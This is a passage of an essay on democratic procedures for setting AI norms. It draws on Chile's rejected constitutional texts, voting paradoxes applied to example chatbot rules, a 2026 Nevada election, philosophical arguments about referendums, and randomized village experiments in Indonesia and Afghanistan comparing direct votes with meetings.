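One explanation for the first rejection is that the electorate that voted on the text differed from the one that chose its drafters. Turnout was 50.6% in the 2020 referendum, according to the preliminary count in El Venezolano Houston's *Participación en plebiscito chileno marcó récord histórico pese a la pandemia*. It fell by 7.7 percentage points for the convention election, according to Universidad del Desarrollo's *Algunas claves para entender la elección de mayo de 2021* (2021). Another 498,000 people cast blank or invalid ballots in that election. Antonio Díaz-Araujo, a founder of the election-data site DecideChile, warned at the time that many people who had voted for a new constitution had not helped choose its drafters, and that citizens who had perhaps never voted before would have to vote on the text.

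Chuaqui, Le Foulon and Olguín (2023), in *Quién vota en Chile*, studied who these citizens were. The 2022 referendum was the first Chilean vote to combine automatic registration with compulsory voting, enforced by a fine. It drew 4,664,258 more people than the 2021 presidential runoff. Many of the newcomers had less education and more moderate views on abortion law than people who always vote. The 2020 electorate had also been unusual, because young people turned out in record numbers while turnout among people over 45 fell.

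Turnout rose so much that comparing percentages across these votes can mislead, as DecideChile's *Plebiscito 2022* (2022) warns. Vote counts are more informative. LyD (2022), a Chilean think tank, estimates that more than 5.4 million more people voted than in the 2020 referendum, and attributes the increase to the importance of the vote as well as the legal duty to take part. About 7.6 million people had therefore voted in 2020, of whom about 5.9 million wanted a new constitution. The consolidated count in Bravo (2022), in *Plebiscito 2022*, shows 4,860,093 votes for the convention's text. So roughly a million people who had asked for a new constitution did not vote for this one, and new voters cannot fully explain its rejection.

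The text might still have passed under voluntary voting. If everyone who approved it had also voted in 2020, they would have made up nearly two thirds of the people who voted that year. The true share was surely lower, since some people who hadn't voted in 2020 approved the text, but the totals don't show by how much. However, the 7,882,958 people who voted against the text were 52% of everyone on the electoral roll, so it would have failed even if everyone who stayed home had voted for it.

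The second attempt largely removed the mismatch. Voting was compulsory in both the council election and the referendum on its text, and turnout was about 85% each time. Rimisp (2023), a research center, found that turnout in December 2023 was only 1.29 points lower than in the 2022 referendum. Voters still rejected the text, so a panel can misjudge the public even when nearly the same electorate chooses it and votes on its work.

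### Objections to the texts

The other main explanation is that voters disliked what the panels wrote. The 2022 text would have declared Chile a plurinational state, replaced the Senate with a chamber of regions and guaranteed access to abortion. Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2022), a right-wing foundation, interpreted the result as a rejection of a complete refounding of the country. The foundation had reason to prefer that interpretation, but the interpretation is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which many supporters of a new constitution voted against this one.

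The evidence for 2023 is more direct. When Ipsos (2023) asked opponents of the second text why they opposed it, 24% said it removed or endangered existing rights, 19% did not trust the council to have written a good proposal, and 17% disagreed with particular articles on subjects that mattered to them. Those who distrusted the council objected to the panel at least as much as to the text. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the result, because supporters and opponents felt about equally well informed. But only 30% of those surveyed considered themselves very well informed, and 56% only somewhat informed.

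Some Chileans were also tired of voting. ALnavío's *Qué le espera a Chile tras rechazar una segunda propuesta de Constitución* (2023) describes widespread distrust and fatigue, and reports that more than 350,000 people filed excuses for not going to the polls in December 2023. But fatigue explains staying away better than it explains voting no, and very few people stayed away.

After the second text was rejected, Javier Macaya, the leader of a conservative party that had campaigned for it, said in Primicias' *Chile* that Chileans "do not want constitutional change". Yet after the first referendum, when the no vote was larger, politicians had concluded that Chileans still wanted a new constitution. A yes-or-no vote on a finished text cannot show whether the people who reject it still want a new constitution.

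Voters could have approved a new constitution in 2020 and then rejected both texts without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 80 out of 100 voters want a new constitution. Forty of them want a left-wing one, 40 want a right-wing one, and each group prefers the existing constitution to the other group's. The remaining 20 want to keep what they have. A vote on whether to have a new constitution passes by 80 to 20, and then each text fails by 60 to 40. The existing constitution is the Condorcet winner because it beats each text head to head. Chile's figures look similar, with 78% for a new constitution and then 38% and 44% for the two texts, but they don't show how many people voted in this pattern.

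### Winning every question and losing the majority

In that example, each text is unpopular. A package can also lack majority support even when every norm in it is popular. Suppose five people vote on three unrelated norms for a chatbot, and each person cares about all three equally.

| | Disclose that it is an AI | Refuse to write campaign ads | Delete chats after 30 days | Questions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
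| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Voter 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Voter 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Result | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | |

Every norm passes, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three questions, so a majority of voters disagree with most of the results. Scholars call this Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who described it in 1976. It happens because voters 4 and 5 belong to all three majorities, while each of the others belongs to only one. The paradox depends on how many questions each person loses, whereas the multiple-election paradox occurs when the winning combination is the one that the fewest people voted for.

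If the group now holds a ratification vote on all three norms together, and people vote yes when they agree with most of the package, the package fails by 3 to 2. So the group ends up with either three new norms or none, depending on whether it votes on them separately or together.

Elections can produce the same reversal. Suppose two slates run for a panel, one promising to adopt all three norms and the other to reject them all. Each person votes for the slate they agree with on more of the norms. Voters 1, 2 and 3 choose the second slate, which wins 3 to 2 and then rejects three norms that would each have passed in a referendum. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after Moisei Ostrogorski, who published a study of political parties in 1902. In the referendum paradox from the section on Gentoo, a panel also decides against the majority of the public, but that occurs only when voters are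 divided into districts. Here all five people vote in a single electorate.

### When the majorities are large enough

Anscombe's paradox can occur when votes are close, as in the example, where each norm has only 60% support. Wagner (1983) showed in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* that the paradox cannot occur if the majorities on the separate questions average at least three quarters of the voters.

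The paradox can occur only if the average rate of agreement is below 75%. More than half the voters must each agree with fewer than half of the decisions, while the others can agree with all of them at most. If exactly half the voters agreed with half the decisions and the other half agreed with all of them, the average would be 75%. The paradox requires more dissatisfied voters than that, and less agreement from each, so the average must be lower.

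The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since many sets of close votes leave most people on the winning side most of the time. With only three questions, an average of two thirds is enough, because a voter who loses most of them wins at most one.

Anthropic's 2023 principles probably met Wagner's condition, because the researchers' cut-off required average agreement of at least 85%. This paradox would therefore have been unlikely to affect a ratification vote on the whole document, though people could still have rejected it because of a single principle or the way researchers had merged the wording. The paradox is a greater risk for contested norms, such as the ban on AI output that only narrowly beat having no policy in Debian's vote.

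### The price of majority support

If the most popular decisions don't form a package that a majority supports, a panel that needs ratification has to give up some of them. In *The Price of Majority Support*, Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022) calculate how much is lost. They count a voter as supporting a package if it matches the voter's opinions on at least half the questions, and then look for the best package that at least half the voters support.

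Some package always has majority support. If fewer than half the voters support a package, a majority supports the one that reverses all its decisions, because anyone who disagrees with most of the first agrees with most of the second. But reversing the most popular decisions produces a poor compromise, as the next table shows for the five voters. A match is one voter agreeing with one decision, so at most 15 matches are possible.

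| Norms adopted | Voters who support the package | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 of 5 | 9 of 15 |
| Any two | 4 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| Any one | 1 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| None | 3 of 5 | 6 of 15 |

The best package with majority support adopts any two of the norms and drops the third. It has eight matches instead of nine, a loss of about 11%. That seems small for a package that four out of five people would ratify. But it also goes against the majority on one norm, and the person who wanted only that norm disagrees with the package on every question.

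Fritsch and Wattenhofer's first bound is on how many majority decisions a package can keep and still have majority support itself. With *t* questions, some package with majority support always matches the majority on at least (*t* + 1)/2 of them, rounded up, and no higher number can be guaranteed. The bound is two for three questions and 38 for a document with 75 principles. In the worst case, drafters who wanted majority support for the whole document would have to go against the majority on 37 principles.

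Counting questions exaggerates the loss when majorities are slim, because a decision that overrules 51% of voters overrules only slightly more people than one that overrules 49%. The second bound therefore counts matches. Fritsch and Wattenhofer prove that, with three questions, there is always a package with majority support that keeps at least five sixths of the matches (about 83%). They also prove that larger versions of the five-voter example get arbitrarily close to this limit.

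Fritsch and Wattenhofer don't have an exact figure for longer lists. They prove that as the number of questions grows, nobody can guarantee more than 2√6 − 4, or about 90%. Their computer calculations narrow the range further, putting the share that drafters can always keep between 71% and 86% for 99 questions, and between 69% and 79% for 999. These are worst cases, and Fritsch and Wattenhofer don't say how often real opinions come near them.

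The results also apply to elections between two parties. As in Ostrogorski's paradox, a party that sides with the majority on every question can lose to one that sides with the minority on every question, so a party may have to adopt some unpopular positions to win. Fritsch and Wattenhofer describe this as a limit on populism.

### Electing a governor and deciding an issue in Nevada

Nevada's November 2026 election shows a milder form of the gap between choosing people and choosing policies. Voters elected Attorney General Aaron Ford governor with 51.5% of the vote, while 62.4% approved Question 7, a voter identification requirement he had opposed. These figures are from Byrne (2026), based on unofficial results from November 5.

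If nearly everyone voted in both contests, at least 14% of voters must have chosen both Ford and the identification rule, because the two shares add up to 113.9%. Voters also approved Question 6, a constitutional right to abortion, with 63.2% of the vote. Ford supported that right, while the defeated governor, Joe Lombardo, opposed it and supported the identification rule. Neither candidate agreed with the majority on both questions, so people who wanted both measures had to accept a governor who disagreed with them on one.

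This shows why an election result is poor evidence of what voters think about any single issue. It is not an example of Ostrogorski's paradox, because Ford held the majority view on one of the two questions, and voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to either. Nevada was not unusual. Byrne compares voter identification measures with the main candidates' results in six states, and the measures did better than the Republican candidate in all six, although Democrats won all six races.

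An elected panel on AI norms would have the same difficulty. Someone might win a seat because voters trust her on children's safety, then cast the deciding vote on whether contributors must disclose AI assistance. Nevadans could correct their governor on voter identification because that issue was on the ballot separately. Voters could correct a panel this way only if they could also vote on particular norms, or at least on the finished text.

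### How far the paradoxes explain Chile

Anscombe's paradox may explain how a text full of popular provisions could fail. Suppose Chileans judged the 2022 text by counting the provisions they agreed with, as the theory assumes. The 62% who rejected it would each have agreed with fewer than half, while the others could have agreed with all of them. Average support for the provisions could then have been as high as 69%, or as low as 19% if opponents liked nothing in the text and supporters liked only half. The result is therefore consistent with a text that was mostly popular or one that was unpopular throughout, and Chileans never voted on the articles individually.

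The assumption that people count provisions is also doubtful. A voter may agree with nearly everything in a constitution and reject it over one article on abortion or property. The 17% of opponents in the Ipsos survey who objected to particular articles on subjects important to them may have voted this way. When single provisions matter this much to voters, Wagner's condition cannot guarantee that a package will pass, because it only limits how many questions a majority can lose.

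The election results don't establish that Ostrogorski's paradox occurred in the second attempt, when voters gave right-wing lists a majority in May 2023 and rejected their text in December. That would require evidence that most voters disagreed with the winners on the main constitutional questions when they elected them. Chile also had several lists rather than two, and the largest won barely a third of the vote, so a text that appealed mainly to that list's supporters could fail without any paradox. Some people may also have used the May election to judge Boric's government, much as Nevadans may have chosen a governor for reasons unrelated to voter identification. The two main right-wing lists won 56% in May and the text won 44% in December, but the difference doesn't show how many people switched sides, because those who cast blank or invalid ballots in May could have cast valid votes in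 December.

Neither paradox explains why the drafters, who knew a referendum was coming, didn't write something that could pass. In the agenda-setter model from the California section, a proposer goes no further than the median voter will accept. Chile's two panels may have misjudged what that voter would accept. Some members may also have preferred losing with a text they believed in to winning with a compromise. Members content with the 1980 constitution had little to lose, because a no vote kept it in force.

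### Ratification with more than one text

Chile's two referendums served the main purpose of ratification by protecting the public from texts that most voters did not want, but they were much less useful for finding an acceptable one. The Expert Commission's first draft may have come closer, since the commission's members represented parties across Congress, but voters never had the chance to accept it. The hourglass plan for an AI constitution would give the drafting to a group more like that commission than like either elected body, so Chile's failures aren't direct evidence against it.

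With a ranked ballot like Debian's, Chilean voters could have compared the experts' draft, the council's text and the existing constitution. The results would have shown whether a majority preferred the experts' draft to each of the others. A panel writing AI norms could likewise submit two or three complete drafts, with the current rules as the default. To prepare a draft likely to pass, it could survey the public on each norm, then look for the package closest to the majority's views among those most people would support, a method Fritsch and Wattenhofer suggest.

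What happens if voters reject a draft needs to be planned as carefully as the draft itself. If voters turned down a public constitution for AI, companies would presumably go on using their own. A company that preferred its own text would then have reason to hope that the public's drafters overreached, so it would have little incentive to help them find a compromise.

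## Legitimacy, and the village experiments that compared direct votes with meetings

Even a coherent set of norms can fail if people don't accept how a group chose it. One Debian developer left the project the day after the vote on AI tools closed. Philosophers disagree about which procedure deserves acceptance. Two field experiments, in Indonesia and Afghanistan, randomly assigned villages to choose public projects by direct vote or at a meeting, then compared how happy people were with each procedure.

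### An equal say, or reasons and accountability

The main argument for a direct vote is that it gives everyone an equal say, including people who lack powerful friends or don't speak well in meetings. A clear result is also hard to dismiss as the view of a few insiders. But people don't have an equal say in writing the options, which in California took money and lawyers. A result is also easy to dismiss when turnout is low, as happened when Facebook's users voted.

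Defenders of elected panels point out that members can explain their decisions, that voters can replace them, and that they can protect people who would lose a referendum. Gentoo's council gave reasons for its ban, but voters in a referendum don't have to give any, so a minority has no official reasoning to challenge. But accountability is weaker when one election covers many subjects, as in Nevada.

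The claim about minorities is the least certain of the three. Panel members can listen to a minority and offer it a compromise, which thousands of separate voters can't easily do. But the majority elects most of them and may expect them to share its prejudices. A list of rights that neither voters nor panel members can override would protect minorities more reliably, and a community could adopt one under either procedure.

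### Whether fundamental decisions belong to the people

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that certain decisions must go to a referendum because representatives have no right to make them. John Locke held that legislators receive their power from the people and can't hand it to anyone else. On this view, a parliament may pass ordinary laws but may not take the country into a union that would make laws in its place. The political theorist Richard Tuck considers the division between a sovereign people and a government that acts for it "a basic fact of modern politics". He argues that under modern constitutions the people settle fundamental laws by referendum and leave the rest to representatives.

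Trueblood (2024), in *Referendums as Representative Democracy*, accepts that this division is influential but rejects the reasoning behind it. She thinks the people can be the ultimate source of authority without having a fixed set of decisions that only they may make. Belgium and Indonesia, for example, don't require referendums to change their constitutions. She still sees good reasons to hold referendums on important questions. When a decision will be very hard to reverse, for instance, a democracy should, in her view, do everything it can to get it right.

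Trueblood (2018), in *The Uses and Abuses of Referendums*, argues that a referendum, like an election, gives representatives direction, but with more specific instructions. Representatives are still needed to carry out the result and fit it together with other laws. AI norms need the same kind of work. If users voted for "never tell a white lie", someone would still have to decide whether a model may play a lying character in a story, then train it accordingly.

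Tuck's argument is hard to apply to AI companies. It concerns power that the people have lent to their representatives, whereas OpenAI controls ChatGPT because it owns it. Users never lent the company that power, so they can't reclaim it on Locke's grounds. The argument fits governments better. If a legislature wanted to let an AI system make binding legal decisions without human review, a follower of Locke could object that the legislature was giving away power it only held in trust. Few people would raise that objection to a rule on disclosing AI assistance.

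Trueblood's account is also hard to apply to companies, because direction from voters is useful only if the people receiving it have to answer for ignoring it. Legislators who disregard a referendum risk losing the next election, but OpenAI's staff don't face elections. Her account would therefore work better if voters directed an elected panel rather than the company.

### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

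All these arguments assume that the public should have a say in AI norms. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. One of his five objections is that this demand is poorly justified because it doesn't meet a real need for democratic legitimation. He also argues that broad participation would duplicate existing forms of governance and use a lot of resources.

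The objection about legitimation has some force for a chatbot that people can stop using, but less for AI that governments use. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Noorman and Swierstra, 2023) describes how AI is changing the way authorities make decisions that bind everyone, such as managing traffic, distributing energy and setting priorities for fines or public funds. A driver can't opt out of the city's traffic system. The case for public control is therefore stronger for these systems than for a private chatbot's tone, with widely used chatbots somewhere in between.

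Whether public participation would duplicate existing governance depends on how well legislatures do the job. According to Frazier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised the possibility of democratic institutions shaping AI constitutions but doubts that legislatures could handle such a technical task. Frazier adds that many Americans would automatically reject whatever Congress chose, though he cites no survey to support this. California's legislature did agree on chatbot rules, but those rules were about protecting children, a much narrower subject than a model's whole constitution.

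The objection that democratic procedures take too much time is stronger against some procedures than others. Asking millions of people to study every design decision would take an enormous amount of time, but an elected panel requires most people only to choose its members. A referendum on one norm falls between the two. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight common skeptical arguments as misconceptions, but accepts that democratizing AI may have drawbacks. It also notes that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means, so an argument against mass participation in design may not count against an elected panel.

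Some critics worry instead that public participation changes too little. Frazier warns of "participation washing", in which a company consults people for show. Even a fair and popular consultation is open to this criticism if the company can ignore the answers. The village experiments avoided this problem because the villagers' votes determined which projects went forward.

### The experiment in Indonesia

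*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports what was, to Olken's knowledge, the first experiment to assign a political process at random. In 2005 and 2006 he worked with 49 villages in three parts of Indonesia. The villages were applying to a government program, funded by a World Bank loan, for money to build small infrastructure projects. Each village had to propose a general project and a second one chosen only by women. Olken assigned 17 villages to choose both projects by direct vote and 32 to choose them at meetings.

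About 48 people attended a typical meeting, out of an average village population of 2,200. They included local leaders and between 9 and 15 representatives of the hamlets that make up the village. In the other villages, all adults could vote on the general project and all women on the women's project. The ballot had a picture of each option, and the option with the most votes won. On average 807 people voted, or 79% of those eligible. Voting took about 10 minutes, compared with 3 hours for a meeting.

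Under both procedures, the options came from the hamlets, each of which could nominate one general project and one women's project. The next table shows what the villages chose.

| Type of project | General, by vote | General, at a meeting | Women's, by vote | Women's, at a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or bridge | 59% | 61% | 47% | 32% |
| Water or sanitation | 12% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| Irrigation | 24% | 19% | 12% | 29% |
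| Other | 6% | 6% | 6% | 13% |

The general projects were almost the same. The women's projects differed more, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 17 villages voted, so each village accounts for about 6 percentage points.

The location of the projects changed more than their type. Location matters because nearly everyone Olken interviewed would rather have had a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favorite somewhere else. When women voted, their project was more likely to go to a poorer hamlet. General projects chosen by vote tended to go to less populous hamlets nearer the center of the village. This is surprising because large hamlets have more votes. Olken suggests that large hamlets may have tried to win alone, while smaller ones saw that they needed allies. He found no significant effect on whether projects went to hamlets where an ethnic or religious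 minority lived, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

Direct votes made villagers much more satisfied. The share who said the project matched their wishes very much or somewhat was 21 percentage points higher than in the meeting villages. The share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher, and overall satisfaction with the program was higher by 13 points. Villagers were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute something to construction, usually labor. The program had not yet decided which projects to fund, so people were reacting to their village's choice of project rather than to a finished one. Only 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the women's projects later received money.

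The results also bear on the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's hope, quoted in Trueblood (2018), that during a referendum "apathy will give way to concern, ignorance to information". People in the voting villages were 19 points more likely to know which general project had won and where it would go, and 34 points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them. But they were no more likely to have discussed village development with family, officials or anyone else.

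### How much of the effect came from the procedure

People might have been happier with direct votes because they liked voting or because the votes produced projects they preferred. Olken thinks the procedure mattered in itself, partly because satisfaction rose mainly among those who had gained a vote. Both men and women rated the general project as fairer when the village had voted on it. For the women's project, on which only women voted, women's ratings of fairness rose but men's barely changed.

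Second, he compared villagers' answers after adjusting for the type of project, whether it was in the villager's own hamlet, and whether it was the one the villager wanted. The table gives the effect of a direct vote before and after these adjustments. The first four rows use a scale from 0 to 100, and the last row is in percentage points.

| Question | Effect of a direct vote | After adjusting for the project |
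|---|---|---|
| Did the project match your wishes? | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Was the choice fair? | +6.0 | +4.9 |
| Did it match the people's aspirations? | +5.0 | +3.8 |
| Will you benefit personally? | +12.6 | +8.5 |
| Will you contribute anything? | +16.8 | +10.2 |

Most of each effect remains after the adjustment, so better projects can't easily explain the whole difference. But the estimates shrink by between a fifth and two fifths, which suggests that the choice of project played some part. The adjustment is less reliable because Olken asked villagers which of the available projects they preferred only after the choice was made, so some may have claimed to prefer the winner. The effects were modest on the questions about fairness and the people's aspirations, which come closest to measuring perceived legitimacy.

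Hidden bargains are another possible explanation. In one village, the head wanted the general project to go to Hamlet Five. When he learned that there would be a vote, he persuaded people in Hamlet Four to support that project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. If such promises were common, villagers may have been pleased with the promise rather than with the vote. Only two people in Olken's survey said that anyone had offered them something for their support, but he doesn't rule this explanation out.

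### The experiment in Afghanistan

The Afghan experiment was larger, and its meetings worked more like an elected panel. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, studied 250 villages in ten districts. Each village had elected a development council, averaging about 16 members, to spend a government grant of up to $60,000. Half the villages then chose their projects by secret ballot, in which at least half the eligible voters had to take part. In the other half, the council held an open meeting and made the final decision itself after the discussion. In both groups, the council consulted villagers before drawing up the list of options.

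On average, 251 people voted in each referendum village and 143 attended each meeting. Council members dominated the meetings. About half of them spoke, compared with one in eight of the men attending and one in twenty of the women. Observers judged that council members had more influence than anyone else in 98% of the meetings they watched, and that the council alone determined the final choice in 35%.

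To find out whose preferences shaped the choice of project, Beath and colleagues asked people beforehand which project their village should choose. They questioned ten randomly selected male heads of household in each village, a group of male leaders and a group of influential women. Under both procedures, villages were more likely to choose projects that ordinary men wanted. The male leaders' preferences affected the choice only in villages that held meetings. Beath and colleagues didn't survey a random sample of women beforehand, so they can't show whether referendums brought the projects closer to what ordinary women wanted.

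The location of projects suggests the same influence. In villages where the headman had been in office since before the choice, projects chosen by referendum were roughly two thirds farther from his house than those chosen at meetings. The estimate is imprecise and covers only some of the villages. But the pattern did not appear for projects from other programs or in villages where a new headman had taken over, which makes coincidence less likely.

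Leaders also seem to have shaped the list of options. In meeting villages, councils were more likely to propose projects that male leaders wanted. This tendency was weak in referendum villages, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. If the difference was real, councils that expected a public vote offered a more popular list, perhaps because voters couldn't change it later. Even so, about 40% of the men interviewed in both groups said the list left out important projects.

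Villagers were more satisfied after referendums. The survey asked whether they approved of their leaders' work and decisions and whether their household was better off. An index combining the answers, measured in standard deviations of a single answer, was 0.084 higher in the referendum villages. The effect was small, but most of it (0.073) remained after Beath and colleagues adjusted for the kind of project chosen and for whose preferences it matched. It was also fairly durable. Olken, who had surveyed people soon after the decision, warned that their satisfaction might fade, but the Afghan survey still found the effect at least ten months after the decision.

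Although the referendums increased satisfaction, the published version of the study, *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), reports no systematic evidence that they increased the average impact of the chosen projects. A referendum can therefore make a decision more acceptable without making it more effective. The finding also counts against the usual defense of leaders' influence, that they know better which projects will help. If the Afghan leaders had known much better, the projects chosen at meetings should have had more impact than those chosen by referendum.

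### Why the two experiments differ

Direct votes clearly reduced leaders' influence in Afghanistan but had little effect on general projects in Indonesia. One possible reason is that the Indonesian study covered only 49 villages, too few to detect small changes. Beath and colleagues suggest two others. Indonesian villages received this funding repeatedly, so groups could take turns and trade favors from year to year, while Afghan villagers couldn't count on another grant. Indonesia had also made village leaders more accountable after the Suharto government fell in 1998, so elites there may have had less control for a vote to reduce.

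The Afghan councils show that electing a panel isn't enough to make it accountable. Villages were supposed to hold new elections every four years, but nobody organized them, so members had little reason to fear losing their seats. About 40% of the members and 70% of the council heads already belonged to the village elite. The experiment is stronger evidence against panels whose members don't expect to face voters again than against panels with regular elections, such as Gentoo's council, which its developers elect every year.

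### From village projects to AI norms

The villagers had several advantages over people voting on AI norms. They knew what a road or a well was and could judge which one they needed. They would live with the result, and there was little doubt about who belonged to the village. In Indonesia, officials delivered voting cards to eligible voters and set up polling places in or near each hamlet. A chatbot's users are scattered across the world, and many would first have to learn what a rule meant. Turnout of 79% in a village is therefore not a reason to expect similar turnout among a billion users.

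In Indonesia, the effect also depended on wealth. Olken estimates that a direct vote raised perceived fairness by about 12 points on the 100-point scale in the poorer villages and had practically no effect in the richest ones. He concludes that the results may apply better to poor places than to rich ones. Software developers and most paying users of AI products are far richer than Indonesian villagers, so a vote might increase legitimacy less among them. But wealth may matter only because poor people have less influence at meetings. In that case, a vote could still matter a great deal to AI users who feel that companies ignore them.

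Norms also affect the losing side differently from projects. If a village builds a road instead of a well, the people who wanted the well can still use the road, and they may get their well next year. A ban on AI tools would require people who rely on them to change how they work. The experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to a rule that they think is wrong and must follow every day.

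The finding about elite influence may carry over to AI norms better than the one about satisfaction. Companies, experts and organized groups have clear preferences about these norms, and a panel gives them few people to persuade. A referendum is harder to influence unless the same groups write the question. In both countries the ballots offered options that had come through local meetings or an elected council, whereas OpenAI selected the prompts for its own survey.

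Researchers could test some of this with an experiment that randomly assigned both the procedure and the outcome for an AI norm. Each participant would first say whether chatbots should, for example, tell parents when their children use them heavily. Some would then read that users had voted on the rule and others that an elected panel had decided it, and half of each group would read that their side had won. Suppose that 80% of the winners accept the rule under either procedure, while 50% of the losers accept it after a vote and 40% after a panel's decision. Overall acceptance would be 65% for the vote and 60% for the panel, with the difference due entirely to the losers. The losers' answers are the best measure of perceived legitimacy, because winners already have a reason to accept the result.

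An opinion poll could more simply ask people who they want to decide. The question would have to name the alternatives, such as a vote of all users, an elected panel, a randomly chosen one, the legislature or the company. It would also have to name the norm, because the same person might want experts to write the rules on weapons, a legislature to protect children, and users to decide how much a chatbot should flatter them.
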